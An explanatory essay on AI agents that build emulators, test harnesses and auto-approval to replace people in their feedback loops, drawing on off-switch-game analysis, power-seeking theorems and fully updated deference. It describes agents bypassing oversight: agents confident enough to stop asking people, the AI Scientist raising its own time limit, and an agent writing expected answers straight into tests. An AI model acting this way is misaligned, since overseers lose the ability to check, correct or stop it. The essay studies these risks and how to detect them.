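# AI agents that build tools to replace people in their own feedback loops

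## What people contribute to an agent's feedback loop

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code, and uses the results to choose the next action. This cycle is its feedback loop. Many agents need a person at some points in the loop, for example to run a test on a machine the agent cannot reach, check a result or approve a risky command. Programmers have begun to write software that does these jobs instead, and often they have the agents write it. The agent can then continue without waiting for the person, but the person may know less about what it is doing because they no longer have to look at its work.

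For example, suppose a thermostat's screen stops updating whenever the temperature falls below zero. Its owner has the source code and asks an agent to fix the fault. The agent takes less than a minute to find and rewrite a line that mishandles the minus sign. It then has to stop, because it has no thermostat to test the change on. The owner copies the new program onto the device, puts the sensor in the freezer, waits for the reading to drop, looks at the screen and types "it works, go on". This takes ten minutes. Testing forty changes this way would take the owner six hours and forty minutes.

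*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how far coding agents have spread on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes the loop in steps. The language model proposes a next move. The program around the model searches the reply for requests to use a tool, may ask the user's permission if the tool is sensitive, runs the tool, adds the result to the record of the work and returns the record to the model. The cycle repeats until the task is complete. The only step that mentions a person is the optional request for permission. But the thermostat's owner also took part at the step where the tool runs, trying the program on the device because no tool existed to do that.

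Is the person really the slowest part? At the freezer, plainly. At a keyboard, often not. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives timings for people who shared standard web tasks with an agent called CowPilot: the agent's share took 93.1 seconds on average and the people's interventions 23.9. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. The agent's own running time, which leaves out time spent waiting for the user, came close to the length of the whole session. (That clock misses whatever the developers did before and after a session, and a trip to the freezer might well fall there.)

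Long waits happen when the person has to do something by hand, has too much to read, or has gone home. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that let the company's coding agent, Codex, write every line of a product. As the code came faster, the team's capacity to test it by hand became the bottleneck. Single runs often lasted more than six hours while the staff slept. An agent that needs an answer at night has to wait until someone wakes up, however quickly that person then replies.

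### Four contributions in one reply

The message "It works, go on" contains an observation, a judgement and permission. The owner observed that the screen showed −5 and kept updating, and judged that this was good enough, though perhaps the digits sat a little off centre. "Go on" gives permission for the next change. The owner also contributes awareness of what the agent is doing, which the message doesn't mention. This awareness comes from doing the test, because nobody can carry a new program to a device, watch it run and approve it without learning that the agent has been changing the display code.

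People contribute to an agent's feedback loop in several ways, and the differences become clear when someone tries to automate them. Software testers have long separated running a test from judging its result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) describes a test as a stimulus to a system followed by an observation of its response, and treats deciding whether that response is acceptable as a separate problem. A human has to decide when no automatic procedure can, and the effort this takes limits how far testing can run by itself.

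Usage data give a rough idea of how often agents stop for each contribution. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the reasons why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, hands control back to its user. In 35% of cases it was offering a choice between approaches, and in 13% it was clarifying a vague request. Both call for judgement. In 21% it needed diagnostic information or test results, which are observations. Missing credentials or access accounted for 12% and approval before an action for 11%, both of which are forms of permission. Anthropic's own model did the sorting, so the percentages are approximate. The table has no row for awareness, since an agent does not stop work just to keep someone informed.

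People also give agents a lot of feedback that the agents didn't request. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users corrected its output, rejected it or reported a failure after roughly 46% of their prompts. Counting only the agent's questions would therefore badly understate how much of the judging people do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined decisions in some 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, including what counts as done, and about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan.

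Unlike the other contributions, awareness is something people seldom set out to supply. They gain it while observing, judging and permitting, so removing those jobs also reduces awareness, even if nobody intended that. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) cites an older navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris. When the automation failed, the operators who had left most of the steering to it understood the situation less well and were slower to choose a response. Coding differs from navigation, but a second study cited in the paper found a similar problem: people who came back to a computer-using agent after an absence had to work out what had happened from long, repetitive records. People can also lose awareness while still giving permission, if they approve prompts all day and stop reading them.

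### The tools and what they replace

A substitute is any tool that supplies what a person would otherwise contribute. Five kinds recur, and all of them are useful for the thermostat.

| Tool | Definition | For the thermostat | Contribution it can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Software that behaves like a particular device or service, so that people or agents can test programs without the original | A simulated thermostat on the agent's computer, with a screen the agent can read | Observation |
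| Minimal reproduction | The smallest program or sequence of steps that still shows a given bug | Three lines of code that send −1 to the display routine and freeze it | Observation: nobody has to make the fault happen again by hand |
| Mock | A stand-in for part of a system that returns prepared answers during a test | A fake sensor that always reads −5 | The preparation for an observation: no freezer |
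| Test harness | Code that runs a program under set conditions and reports whether it behaved as required | A script that tries every temperature from −30 to 40 and lists the failures | Observation, and judgement if it includes an oracle |
| Oracle | A trusted reference for the right output, such as an older working program | The program from last year's model, which never froze | Judgement |

How useful each of these is depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely its responses match those of the real device, service or person. If an emulated thermostat's screen never froze, every version of the program would pass, including the broken one.

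Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness for oracles by comparing a real oracle, D, with the ground truth, G, an imaginary oracle that is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) implies D(a)). In general, no oracle is both, and G is unknowable except in trivial cases. When a loop runs unattended, an incomplete oracle rejects good work, and the agent gets stuck until someone eventually investigates. If the oracle is unsound, it accepts bad work and the loop continues with no sign of a problem.

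None of the five tools gives an agent permission to act. To automate that, people change a setting or use an automatic reviewer, a program that approves or refuses in their place. Willison (2025) notes in *Designing agentic loops* that coding agents ask for approval before almost every command by default, but each has a mode that approves everything. Willison calls that mode dangerous but key to the most productive results. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience used it in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a shift from giving permission at each step to staying aware of what the agent is doing and stepping in.

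Awareness itself has no substitute. A log can help a person to know what an agent did, but only if the person reads it.

People can leave the checking of an agent's work to other agents and still decide whether to approve it. In AppLooper, a system that He and colleagues built, one agent checks each version of an application against its owner's stated requirements, while others act as users and testers. The owner still tries the application and decides whether to release it, and an approval covers only the exact version the owner inspected. In a trial with 30 participants, 16 said they trusted the AppLooper application more at the point of release, and 3 said they trusted the one from a simpler loop more. Trust is a weak measure here, though. In work that He and colleagues cite, a better record of an agent's actions raised people's confidence without clearly making their judgements more accurate.

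### When a substitute pays for itself

Suppose a substitute takes B minutes to build, a test by a human takes h minutes and an automatic test takes m. After n tests the automatic route has cost B + nm minutes and the human route nh. Building pays once

n > B / (h − m).

Suppose the thermostat's emulator takes two hours to build (B = 120), and each test takes 10 minutes without it (h = 10) and half a minute with it (m = 0.5). The threshold is 120 / 9.5, or about 12.6 tests, so the emulator saves time overall from the 13th test. Over forty tests, it cuts the total from 400 minutes to 140, including the time to build it.

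Agents make B small. A developer writing for the software consultancy Scott Logic (2025) had an agent write a layout engine, the code that works out where boxes go on a web page. The developer then needed only two short prompts to get a tool that ran the same layouts through a real browser for comparison. If B falls to 20 minutes, the thermostat's emulator saves time from the third test. Because h is elapsed time, it includes the hours when the person is asleep. If h is eight hours, an emulator that takes two hours to build saves time on its first use.

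However, B recurs as the product changes. Partway through the Scott Logic project, the agent went through its loop perhaps ten times looking for a fault in its layout code before it found that nobody had updated the test harness for the newly added features. In *When Should a Test Be Automated?*, Marick (1998) argues that every automated test has a limited life because changes to the product eventually break it, and repairing it takes about as much work as writing it again.

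The bigger problem is that the sum counts only time and leaves out what the person would have noticed. Marick, a professional tester, watched a colleague spot an odd flicker in a mouse pointer, follow it up and find a significant bug. He had also heard of an automated suite that kept passing after certain pop-up windows began to open beyond the edge of the screen, where only the tool could find them. Tools are better than people at catching other things, such as errors in the seventh decimal place. But the owner at the freezer might notice that the thermostat's case is hot, which nobody would have written a test for.

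As a hypothetical example, if one hand test in twenty reveals a fault that nobody had thought to test for, and catching it early saves 100 minutes, each hand test saves five minutes on average. The two-hour emulator then saves time overall only from the 27th test instead of the 13th. No one knows such numbers in advance, which is probably why people leave them out. Marick chose to measure what automation loses by the number of bugs missed, and to guess that number, because he preferred "imprecise but useful methods over precise but misleading ones".

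### Who decided, and what to ask

A tool that replaces a person in an agent's feedback loop can originate in three ways: a person tells the agent to build it, the agent proposes it and a person accepts, or the agent builds it without being asked. The finished tool may look the same in each case, so a record of how it began may be needed to tell them apart.

Lopopolo's team had too few people to test its product, so the engineers decided to reduce the need for human testers. They had Codex write tooling that let it launch the application, operate it through a browser's developer tools, read its logs, reproduce bugs and check its own fixes. They also made human review of code changes optional.

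Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, recommends that agents review the results of each step of their work and suggest improvements to the specifications and checks that govern it. At first, people approve each suggestion individually. Later, Morris suggests, they might let any suggestion with a high enough score take effect automatically. People would then be approving a rule, and may never see the particular tools added under that rule.

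Clear examples of the third are harder to find and easy to overstate. The agent in the Scott Logic project had about twenty tests to check against the browser. Instead of running the comparison tool separately for each test, it wrote a script, without being asked, that ran them all at once. The script saved repeated runs of a tool the developer had requested and didn't replace a person. The developer had also already told the agent to work autonomously and stop only when every test passed. Saving steps on an assigned task fully explains the script. Whether capable agents would have a general reason to need people less is a theoretical question, and a script like this is no evidence either way.

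Cases differ in what the substitute replaced, who decided on it, how anyone checked it against reality, and what the person could still see and stop.

For the layout engine, the browser comparison replaced a person's observation and judgement, because a person no longer had to look at layouts and decide whether they were right. The developer decided to use the comparison.

The agent had an unusually good way to check its work, because a real browser could give the right answer for any layout it tried, to within a fraction of a pixel. The developer still worried that the tests might always pass, even when the layouts were wrong, so he or she had the agent build a page that displayed the layouts and looked at them. The browser could check only the layouts that somebody had thought to try. When the developer finally ran a test suite that people had made for a similar engine in 2015, it turned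 up a couple of small edge cases, after some 350 of the agent's own tests had passed.

The developer could see what the agent was doing and stop it. They had allowed only specific commands, started the increments one by one and read the agent's reasoning as it worked. In the first increment, they noticed that the agent had written its expected answers straight into the tests without consulting the browser, and they rewrote the instructions. The developer advises others to stop watching once such a loop runs well and do something more worthwhile.

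## Why an agent might gain from needing people less

AI systems built for unrelated purposes may still have reasons to do some of the same things. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. His examples include protecting oneself from harm and acquiring resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, describes a robot that exists only to play chess. Being turned off would end its games, which is a very bad outcome by the robot's own measure, so a capable enough robot would act to prevent it, even though nobody gave it a fear of being turned off. Omohundro also argued that such a system would treat barriers as problems to solve, and he counted time among the basic resources that help with almost any goal.

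In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) introduced the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An agent could likewise have a good reason to write an emulator without anything like a wish to be rid of its user.

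### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, which model choice using a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as the environment allows.

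Suppose a cleaning robot can either shut down for good or drive to one of three rooms and stay there. Assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes. Over an unlimited future, the robot's average reward is the number assigned to the outcome it ends in. Shutdown gets the 4 in only six of the 24 possible assignments, so driving to a room is optimal in the other 18. This is true even if the robot doesn't value staying on for its own sake, because three of the four outcomes require it to be on.

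Turner and colleagues prove a general version. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. If the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. In this sense, they write that "most" reward functions favour the first action. For an agent that maximises average reward, most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid permanent shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most possible scoring rules would favour avoiding an immediate death, including rules that look nothing like the real ones.

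They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shut-down state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

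The proofs need strong assumptions. The environment must be finite and have the right symmetries, and the agent must observe all of it and choose optimally. The proofs also count every reassignment equally, even though designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but haven't proved that.

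The shutdown result is also limited because it concerns average reward over an endless future. A finite wait doesn't change that average, whether an agent waits ten minutes or ten years for somebody to look at a thermostat. The theorem therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid a permanent stop, but not a delay. To argue that an agent would gain from needing people less because it would save time, we have to add an assumption that time matters.

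### When faster feedback helps

Suppose an agent has a deadline, and a tool gives the same answers as a person but sooner. Any plan that works with the person also works with the tool, because the agent could wait to use the answer until the person would have replied. The best plan with the tool is therefore at least as good as the best plan with the person, ignoring the time and resources needed to build the tool. It is better if the time saved allows another attempt that might succeed.

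For example, suppose the thermostat's owner needs a fix within two hours, each test by hand takes ten minutes, and each change has an independent one-in-ten chance of working. The agent has time for 12 tests by hand, which give it a 72% chance of success. If it spends 20 minutes building an emulator that runs each test in half a minute, it has time for 200 tests and is almost certain to succeed. But if the emulator takes 115 minutes to build, the agent has time for only ten tests and its chance of success is 65%, so it would do better to keep asking the owner to test by hand.

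Delay can also make a result less valuable when there is no deadline. If a result loses 1% of its value every hour, it loses nearly 8% during an eight-hour wait for somebody to wake up.

The claim here is therefore narrower than instrumental convergence as a whole. A faster source of feedback is useful for most goals that have a deadline or suffer from delay, if it is accurate enough and doesn't take too much work to build. Bostrom makes related points about time, technology and information. He notes that in formal models, the value of information is the difference between the expected results of the best decisions with and without it. This value is never negative in these models, but it is zero if the information wouldn't change any decision, so even a test that runs in a millisecond is no use to an agent that would do the same thing whether it passed or failed.

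The argument applies to any slow source of feedback, not only to people. An agent would also gain from replacing a slow compiler, and an owner who could answer in half a second would be as useful as the emulator. Bostrom also points out that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Some goals also include a person's opinion. If an agent has to choose a wallpaper that its owner likes, a simulated owner is useful only as far as it predicts the real one.

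People can act on this reason as easily as agents can. *Tools want to become agents*, an early forum post, considers a system that only draws up plans for people to carry out. It argues that for almost any goal, the system's best plan would be to make the system itself an agent that pursues the goal, since it is an unusually effective resource. One commenter replied that a system told to do a limited task and stop would have no reason to propose this. Another asked how to keep people from making a tool more independent bit by bit, because each step "seems like a good idea at the time". This second worry better describes the OpenAI team in Lopopolo's account, whose engineers chose to let their agent test its own work.

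### The off-switch game

A person's reply to an agent can give it information and permission at the same time. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when an agent has a reason to wait for such a reply. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

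- It can act at once without the human's approval, which yields U.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, slightly better than switching off, which is worth 0. If the robot asks a well-informed person, the person will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −20, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

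Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational person who knows what the action is worth is never worse than the alternatives. The advantage over the best alternative is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0)}.

The first term is what the robot gains by asking instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by asking instead of acting. In the example they are 7 and 6, so Δ is 6. If the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible, Δ is positive. The robot then has a reason to leave the off switch working, because the person will use the switch only when doing so helps.

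The original game has no penalty for waiting. Adding a delay penalty of 0.5 lowers the value of asking from 7 to 6.5, which is still far more than 1, so the agent asks.

Now suppose the agent builds its own model of the situation, which makes it 99% sure that the action is worth +10. Acting now appears to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Asking first appears to be worth 9.9 before subtracting the loss from delay. The agent stops asking because that loss is greater than the 0.2 it would gain.

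| Agent's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Act at once | Ask, with no delay cost | Ask, with a delay cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the true probability is still 0.7, the top row gives the real values. The agent acts and gets 1 on average, when asking would have given it 6.5. It loses 5.5 in expected value while believing it has saved 0.3.

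In this example, asking a person avoids a loss of 20 if the bad outcome would otherwise happen, but the delay carries a penalty of 0.5. The agent therefore gains from asking only if it thinks the probability of the bad outcome is above 2.5%. It asks less often when the delay penalty is larger or when it is more confident that the bad outcome won't happen, whether or not that confidence is justified.

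A test harness could raise the agent's confidence this much. If every good action passes a test, and the agent believes that only 2.4% of bad ones do, a pass raises its confidence from 70% to about 99%. If the test is that good and free to run, skipping the person is the right decision, because acting only after a pass is worth about 6.86 on average, compared with 6.5 for asking every time. But if the test passes everything, as an emulated thermostat whose screen never froze would, the true probability that the action is good is still 70% after a pass. The agent makes the same calculation in both cases, so someone has to check the test against reality to tell them apart.

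Whether an agent gains from asking a person also depends on the person's reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows roughly what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. More generally, they prove that if an agent is certain what an action is worth, asking is optimal only if the person is rational.

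In the worked example, suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. For the agent that is 70% confident, asking is worth 7 − 13e before the delay penalty. After subtracting the penalty of 0.5, asking is still better than acting unless the person is wrong more than about 42% of the time. For the agent that is 99% confident, asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e and acting is worth 9.7. Even with no delay penalty, that agent would stop asking a person who was wrong more than about 2% of the time. A person who approves every request without reading it adds no information, so asking them is worth the same as acting, minus the delay penalty.

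Later analyses found a similar balance. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person is irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot a signal about their preferences. If the human is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

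Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that artificially raising an agent's uncertainty eventually makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They recommend that designers represent the real uncertainty accurately instead. That is hard to do when the agent's confidence comes from a test it wrote itself.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person is the robot's only source of information about what its action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. They write that with another source, the robot might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

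Suppose the agent in the worked example could learn the answer by studying the person's past decisions, with a penalty of 0.3. Studying them would be worth 6.7, compared with 6.5 for asking, so the agent would study them, and afterwards the person would have nothing to tell it. If the agent learned the right answer, this would be harmless and would save the person some time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference" concerns an agent that learns the wrong goal. Suppose an agent is uncertain about its ultimate goal and defers to people because they know more about it. Observing them can reduce its uncertainty. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. It will act on its best estimate, averaging over any remaining uncertainty, much as if its goal had been fixed from the start. If the rule it uses to infer goals from people's behaviour is faulty,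 more evidence may not correct the estimate. The agent would already have taken people's objections into account and would still conclude that it should continue.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the problem as a reply from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Its example is an AI meant to satisfy human preferences that decides to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but is unsure what that colour is. Such an AI would have a reason to ask people about the colour, but not about whether to make the paperclips.

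A capable agent might also foresee that it will eventually stop deferring to people, which would give it a reason to avoid being switched off now. One proposed remedy is to make the agent believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people. The agent defers because it expects people's decisions to be informative about the goal, so this belief would also remove its reason to ask them.

The agent that became 99% sure in the worked example shows a small version of the problem. The problem arises when an agent trusts a source of information too much and a person takes too long to answer, even if the agent isn't superintelligent and doesn't resist being switched off.

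### Objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve itself or hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

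Gallow tests the thesis of instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. Given any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. When it has more options or faces a series of decisions, it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better reasoning, and concludes that the thesis is "mostly false".

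Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues partly about what an agent can care about. Gallow criticises earlier formal work, including theirs, for starting with decisions in which different actions can lead to the same outcome and the agent cannot care which action it took. The cleaning robot, for example, could care only about where it ended up. If it could also care about how it got there, some possible goals would favour shutting down by a particular route or never making the trip, and counting final places would no longer be enough to answer the question.

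Keeping options open can make an agent more patient, so the bias towards later choices has little to do with speed. In one example, the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait to see tomorrow's. An agent with random desires will usually wait, because only one of the many possible plans takes the first prize.

Gallow's argument is weaker against the narrower claim about feedback, because that claim doesn't assume random desires. It concerns what would help an agent do a task on which delay hurts performance. But the distinction between useful and worth pursuing applies directly, because an emulator that takes 115 of the available 120 minutes to build would be useful to have but not worth building.

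Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the general argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the argument. For a task with a deadline, the chance of finishing in time is at least a clear measure of how well an action promotes the goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, whereas Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. An agent can benefit from quicker tests whichever view is right.

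A more practical objection is that real agents are trained models, which may not follow optimal policies or calculate the value of asking. Whether a coding agent stops for approval often depends on a setting its user chose. Turner and colleagues accept that learned policies are rarely optimal, but point out that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its behaviour, aims to bring them closer to optimal. Training could also strengthen a habit of carrying on alone, without the agent calculating the value of asking, if it rewards finished tasks and runs that wait for people finish fewer of them. The theorems can't show whether this happens, so it would have to be tested by experiment.

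A model may also simply remove whatever obstacle is in front of it, which requires no view about people, resources or the future. For example, if a test fails because it takes too long, the model gives it more time.

### The AI Scientist and its time limit

In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Screenshots showed that the model proposed raising a two-hour limit after an experiment exceeded it. In another case, it edited an experiment to launch the next run automatically. Sakana described the system as modifying its own execution script, and some readers saw this as instrumental convergence, with an AI system acquiring more computing time and starting new copies of itself.

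In a forum discussion, one commenter compared the screenshots with the code Sakana had released. The system repeatedly edited an experiment file, starting from a template a person had written, and a separate program ran the file after each edit. The time limit in the screenshot appeared to be in the experiment file, which the model was supposed to edit, rather than in the program that ran it. The commenter found no instruction to leave the limit alone and no sandbox (a restricted environment meant to contain a program) for the model to escape from. But the released templates didn't contain that limit, so it probably came from an earlier version, which might have included a warning that nobody outside the company could see.

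The model seems to have made the self-launching edit because it misread part of its instructions as a request to include a certain command. The instructions were that "we" would run the command after each change, where "we" meant the surrounding program. That program would have launched the experiment anyway, so the edit didn't replace a person.

Another commenter thought the model had misunderstood the task rather than tried to deceive anyone, and compared it to a junior engineer who lengthens a time limit to make a failing test pass. They still found the behaviour concerning. If a model removes a limit that people intended to keep, the limit is gone whether or not the model understood its purpose.

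The simpler explanation, that the agent was responding to an error message about running out of time, fits the evidence better. Raising the limit was the obvious fix, though it also gave the experiment more of a useful resource, as Bostrom would predict. It didn't make feedback arrive sooner, because the experiment could now run longer. Raising the limit before any experiment reached it, or looking for similar limits elsewhere, would have been stronger evidence of instrumental reasoning. Even so, Omohundro's prediction that a system will treat barriers as problems to solve doesn't depend on malice or long-term planning. A model that removes each obstacle it meets could eventually remove one meant to protect people.

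### How to tell efficiency from avoidance

An agent trying to save time and an agent with a tendency to avoid people might build the same emulator. An observer can tell them apart only in situations where they would behave differently.

It matters whether the agent replaces a person's permission as well as their observation. If an emulator shows that the thermostat's screen still works, the owner can still reject the change, unless the agent also approves its own changes. Saving time could explain this too, for example if the owner is asleep and the change is easy to undo. That explanation is less convincing if the owner normally replies in seconds and the agent does nothing about much longer delays. The evidence is stronger if someone had told the agent to wait, as people had in some recorded cases.

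Whether the agent discloses the tool is also informative. Mentioning a new emulator takes one line in a log, while hiding it takes extra work and doesn't make any test run faster. Hiding it could save time if the agent expects its owner to forbid the tool, but then the agent is already working around the owner's control. Failing to mention a tool is much weaker evidence than hiding it, since the agent may have left it out of a short summary. The AI Scientist stated in plain text why it was changing the time limit.

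The most direct way to test whether an agent avoids people only to save time is to make asking quick. A tester could have someone available to answer at once, and choose tasks on which the agent is clearly uncertain. Uncertainty matters because, in the worked example, an agent that is 70% confident should ask a well-informed person whenever the loss from the delay is less than 6, but one that is 99% confident should ask whenever the loss is less than 0.2. An agent that was only saving time should start asking again under these conditions.

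If the agent still doesn't ask, it may expect the person to be wrong, or it may have some other reason to avoid them. The tester could check the first explanation by showing the agent beforehand that the person's answers are reliable. Establishing a consistent tendency would take many such trials on different tasks. The AI Scientist's record can't provide this evidence because its loop of editing and running experiments had no step for asking a person.

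## Testing on devices: emulators and remote switches in place of a person at the bench

The developer of OASIS_OS set out to automate every step of testing software on the Sony PSP, a handheld games console from 2004 that other computers have no standard way to control. OASIS_OS is a graphical shell with its own apps and web browser. According to the project's public description, AndrewAltimit's *OASIS_OS*, it began between 2006 and 2008 as PSP "homebrew", software that enthusiasts write for a console.

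According to the project's development journal, a person running a test used to walk to the console, plug in a USB cable, copy the program across, start it and choose a wireless network from a dialog. They then reproduced the bug and reconnected the cable to read the log. Each test took three to five minutes of the person's time, most of it waiting. The project's stated aim was to remove the human from this cycle entirely, so that a script or an AI agent could run it.

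### Seven layers of automation on a PSP

| Layer | What a person used to do | What replaces it | Was it built? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic Wi-Fi | Choose a network from a dialog | A background task joins a saved network a few seconds after start-up | Yes. It works about 80% of the time after a cold start, and retries catch most failures |
| 2. Command server | Check that the program is running, and read its log over USB | The PSP answers short text commands sent over the network | Yes |
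| 3. Remote installation | Copy files over USB and restart the console | Commands send a new program and restart the console, which takes about 20 seconds | Yes, but the first installation still needs the cable |
| 4. Remote controls | Press buttons | Commands add button presses to those from the real controls | Yes |
| 5. Screen capture | Look at the screen | A command returns the contents of the screen's memory, and a script turns them into a picture | Yes |
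| 6. Motor on the power switch | Hold the switch when the console freezes | A small motor pushes the switch | Designed, with a control script, but the journal describes no rescue |
| 7. Recovery program | Repair a console whose main program won't start | A separate small program joins the Wi-Fi and accepts a replacement file | Yes, but someone must hold a button during start-up unless a second motor does it |

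The developer writes "we" for nearly every design decision, including the motor, and doesn't record who first suggested any of the layers. According to the journal, an agent, Claude, built the command server, installed it and operated the console through it. The developer explains that the whole system was meant to let a coding agent work without a person in the cycle, so the developer at least adopted that goal. Nothing in the record suggests that Claude asked for it.

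The design needs a motor because the command server runs inside the program under test, so if the console freezes, the server stops responding and can't be used to restart it. The PSP's power switch is a physical slider, so the design uses the motor to push a rod against it, for ten seconds to turn the console off and then briefly to turn it on. The parts cost about $60. In the wiring described, the rod extends when both control relays are off, so if the relay board failed while the motor still had power, the rod would push the switch.

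It isn't clear whether the motor ever revived a frozen console. The developer writes that restarting by software covers 90% of cases, and that one session ran more than 30 tests with nobody touching the PSP. If one restart in ten had needed the switch, the chance of running 30 tests without needing it would have been about 4% (0.9 to the power of 30). That suggests the motor worked, but the 90% figure looks like a rough guess.

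In this session, the agent worked on a video player that froze after roughly 70 frames. For each test, it changed the code, built the program, sent it to the console and restarted it. It then moved the cursor to the television app, tuned to a channel, captured the screen and read the log. Each cycle took less than 90 seconds on average, so 30 cycles took about 45 minutes. At the journal's figure of five minutes per manual cycle, the same work would have taken a person two and a half hours, not the entire day given in the journal. The agent could also work when nobody was free to walk over to the console.

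The final version played sound continuously but updated the picture only intermittently, like a slideshow. The developer considered this acceptable for such old hardware, a judgement that could not have come from a screen capture. One journal entry describes the streaming as stable indefinitely, while another reports a test of a little over two minutes.

The remote controls and screen capture also bypass some of the hardware. A PSP with a broken backlight would still return a normal picture, because the picture comes from memory. A worn-out button would go unnoticed, because the agent's inputs bypass the physical buttons. None of the commands in the journal returns sound. The developer could still find such faults by picking up the console, but the automatic cycle gave them no reason to.

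### The light bulb

Paul DeCarlo had no such equipment when he used Claude to repair software for smart light bulbs whose manufacturer had shut down its online service. He explains in *Teaching an AI Agent to Talk to a Light Bulb* that the bulbs wouldn't connect reliably to a replacement server at home. The fix was about 120 lines of code in one file, but it took a week of evenings to find.

Claude could read the code and logs and suggest changes. DeCarlo had to fetch a bulb, screw it in and turn the power on and off five times at two-second intervals to reset it. He then connected his laptop to the bulb's temporary Wi-Fi network, ran the script and gave Claude the log. He estimates that the physical work took about 80% of the time. Automating all of it could therefore have made the job up to five times as fast, while speeding up Claude's part could have saved at most a fifth of the time.

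Some of that work was easy to automate. DeCarlo connected the laptop to his home network by cable, which left its Wi-Fi free for a script to move from one bulb's network to the next. Relays like those in the PSP design could also have switched the lamp on and off.

The bulb's flashing was a more important clue. A rapid flash for a minute followed by steady light meant that the bulb had connected, while a continuous slow flash meant something else. Claude repeatedly asked DeCarlo which pattern he saw, but he kept forgetting to say. A light sensor would have been a more reliable way to get this information.

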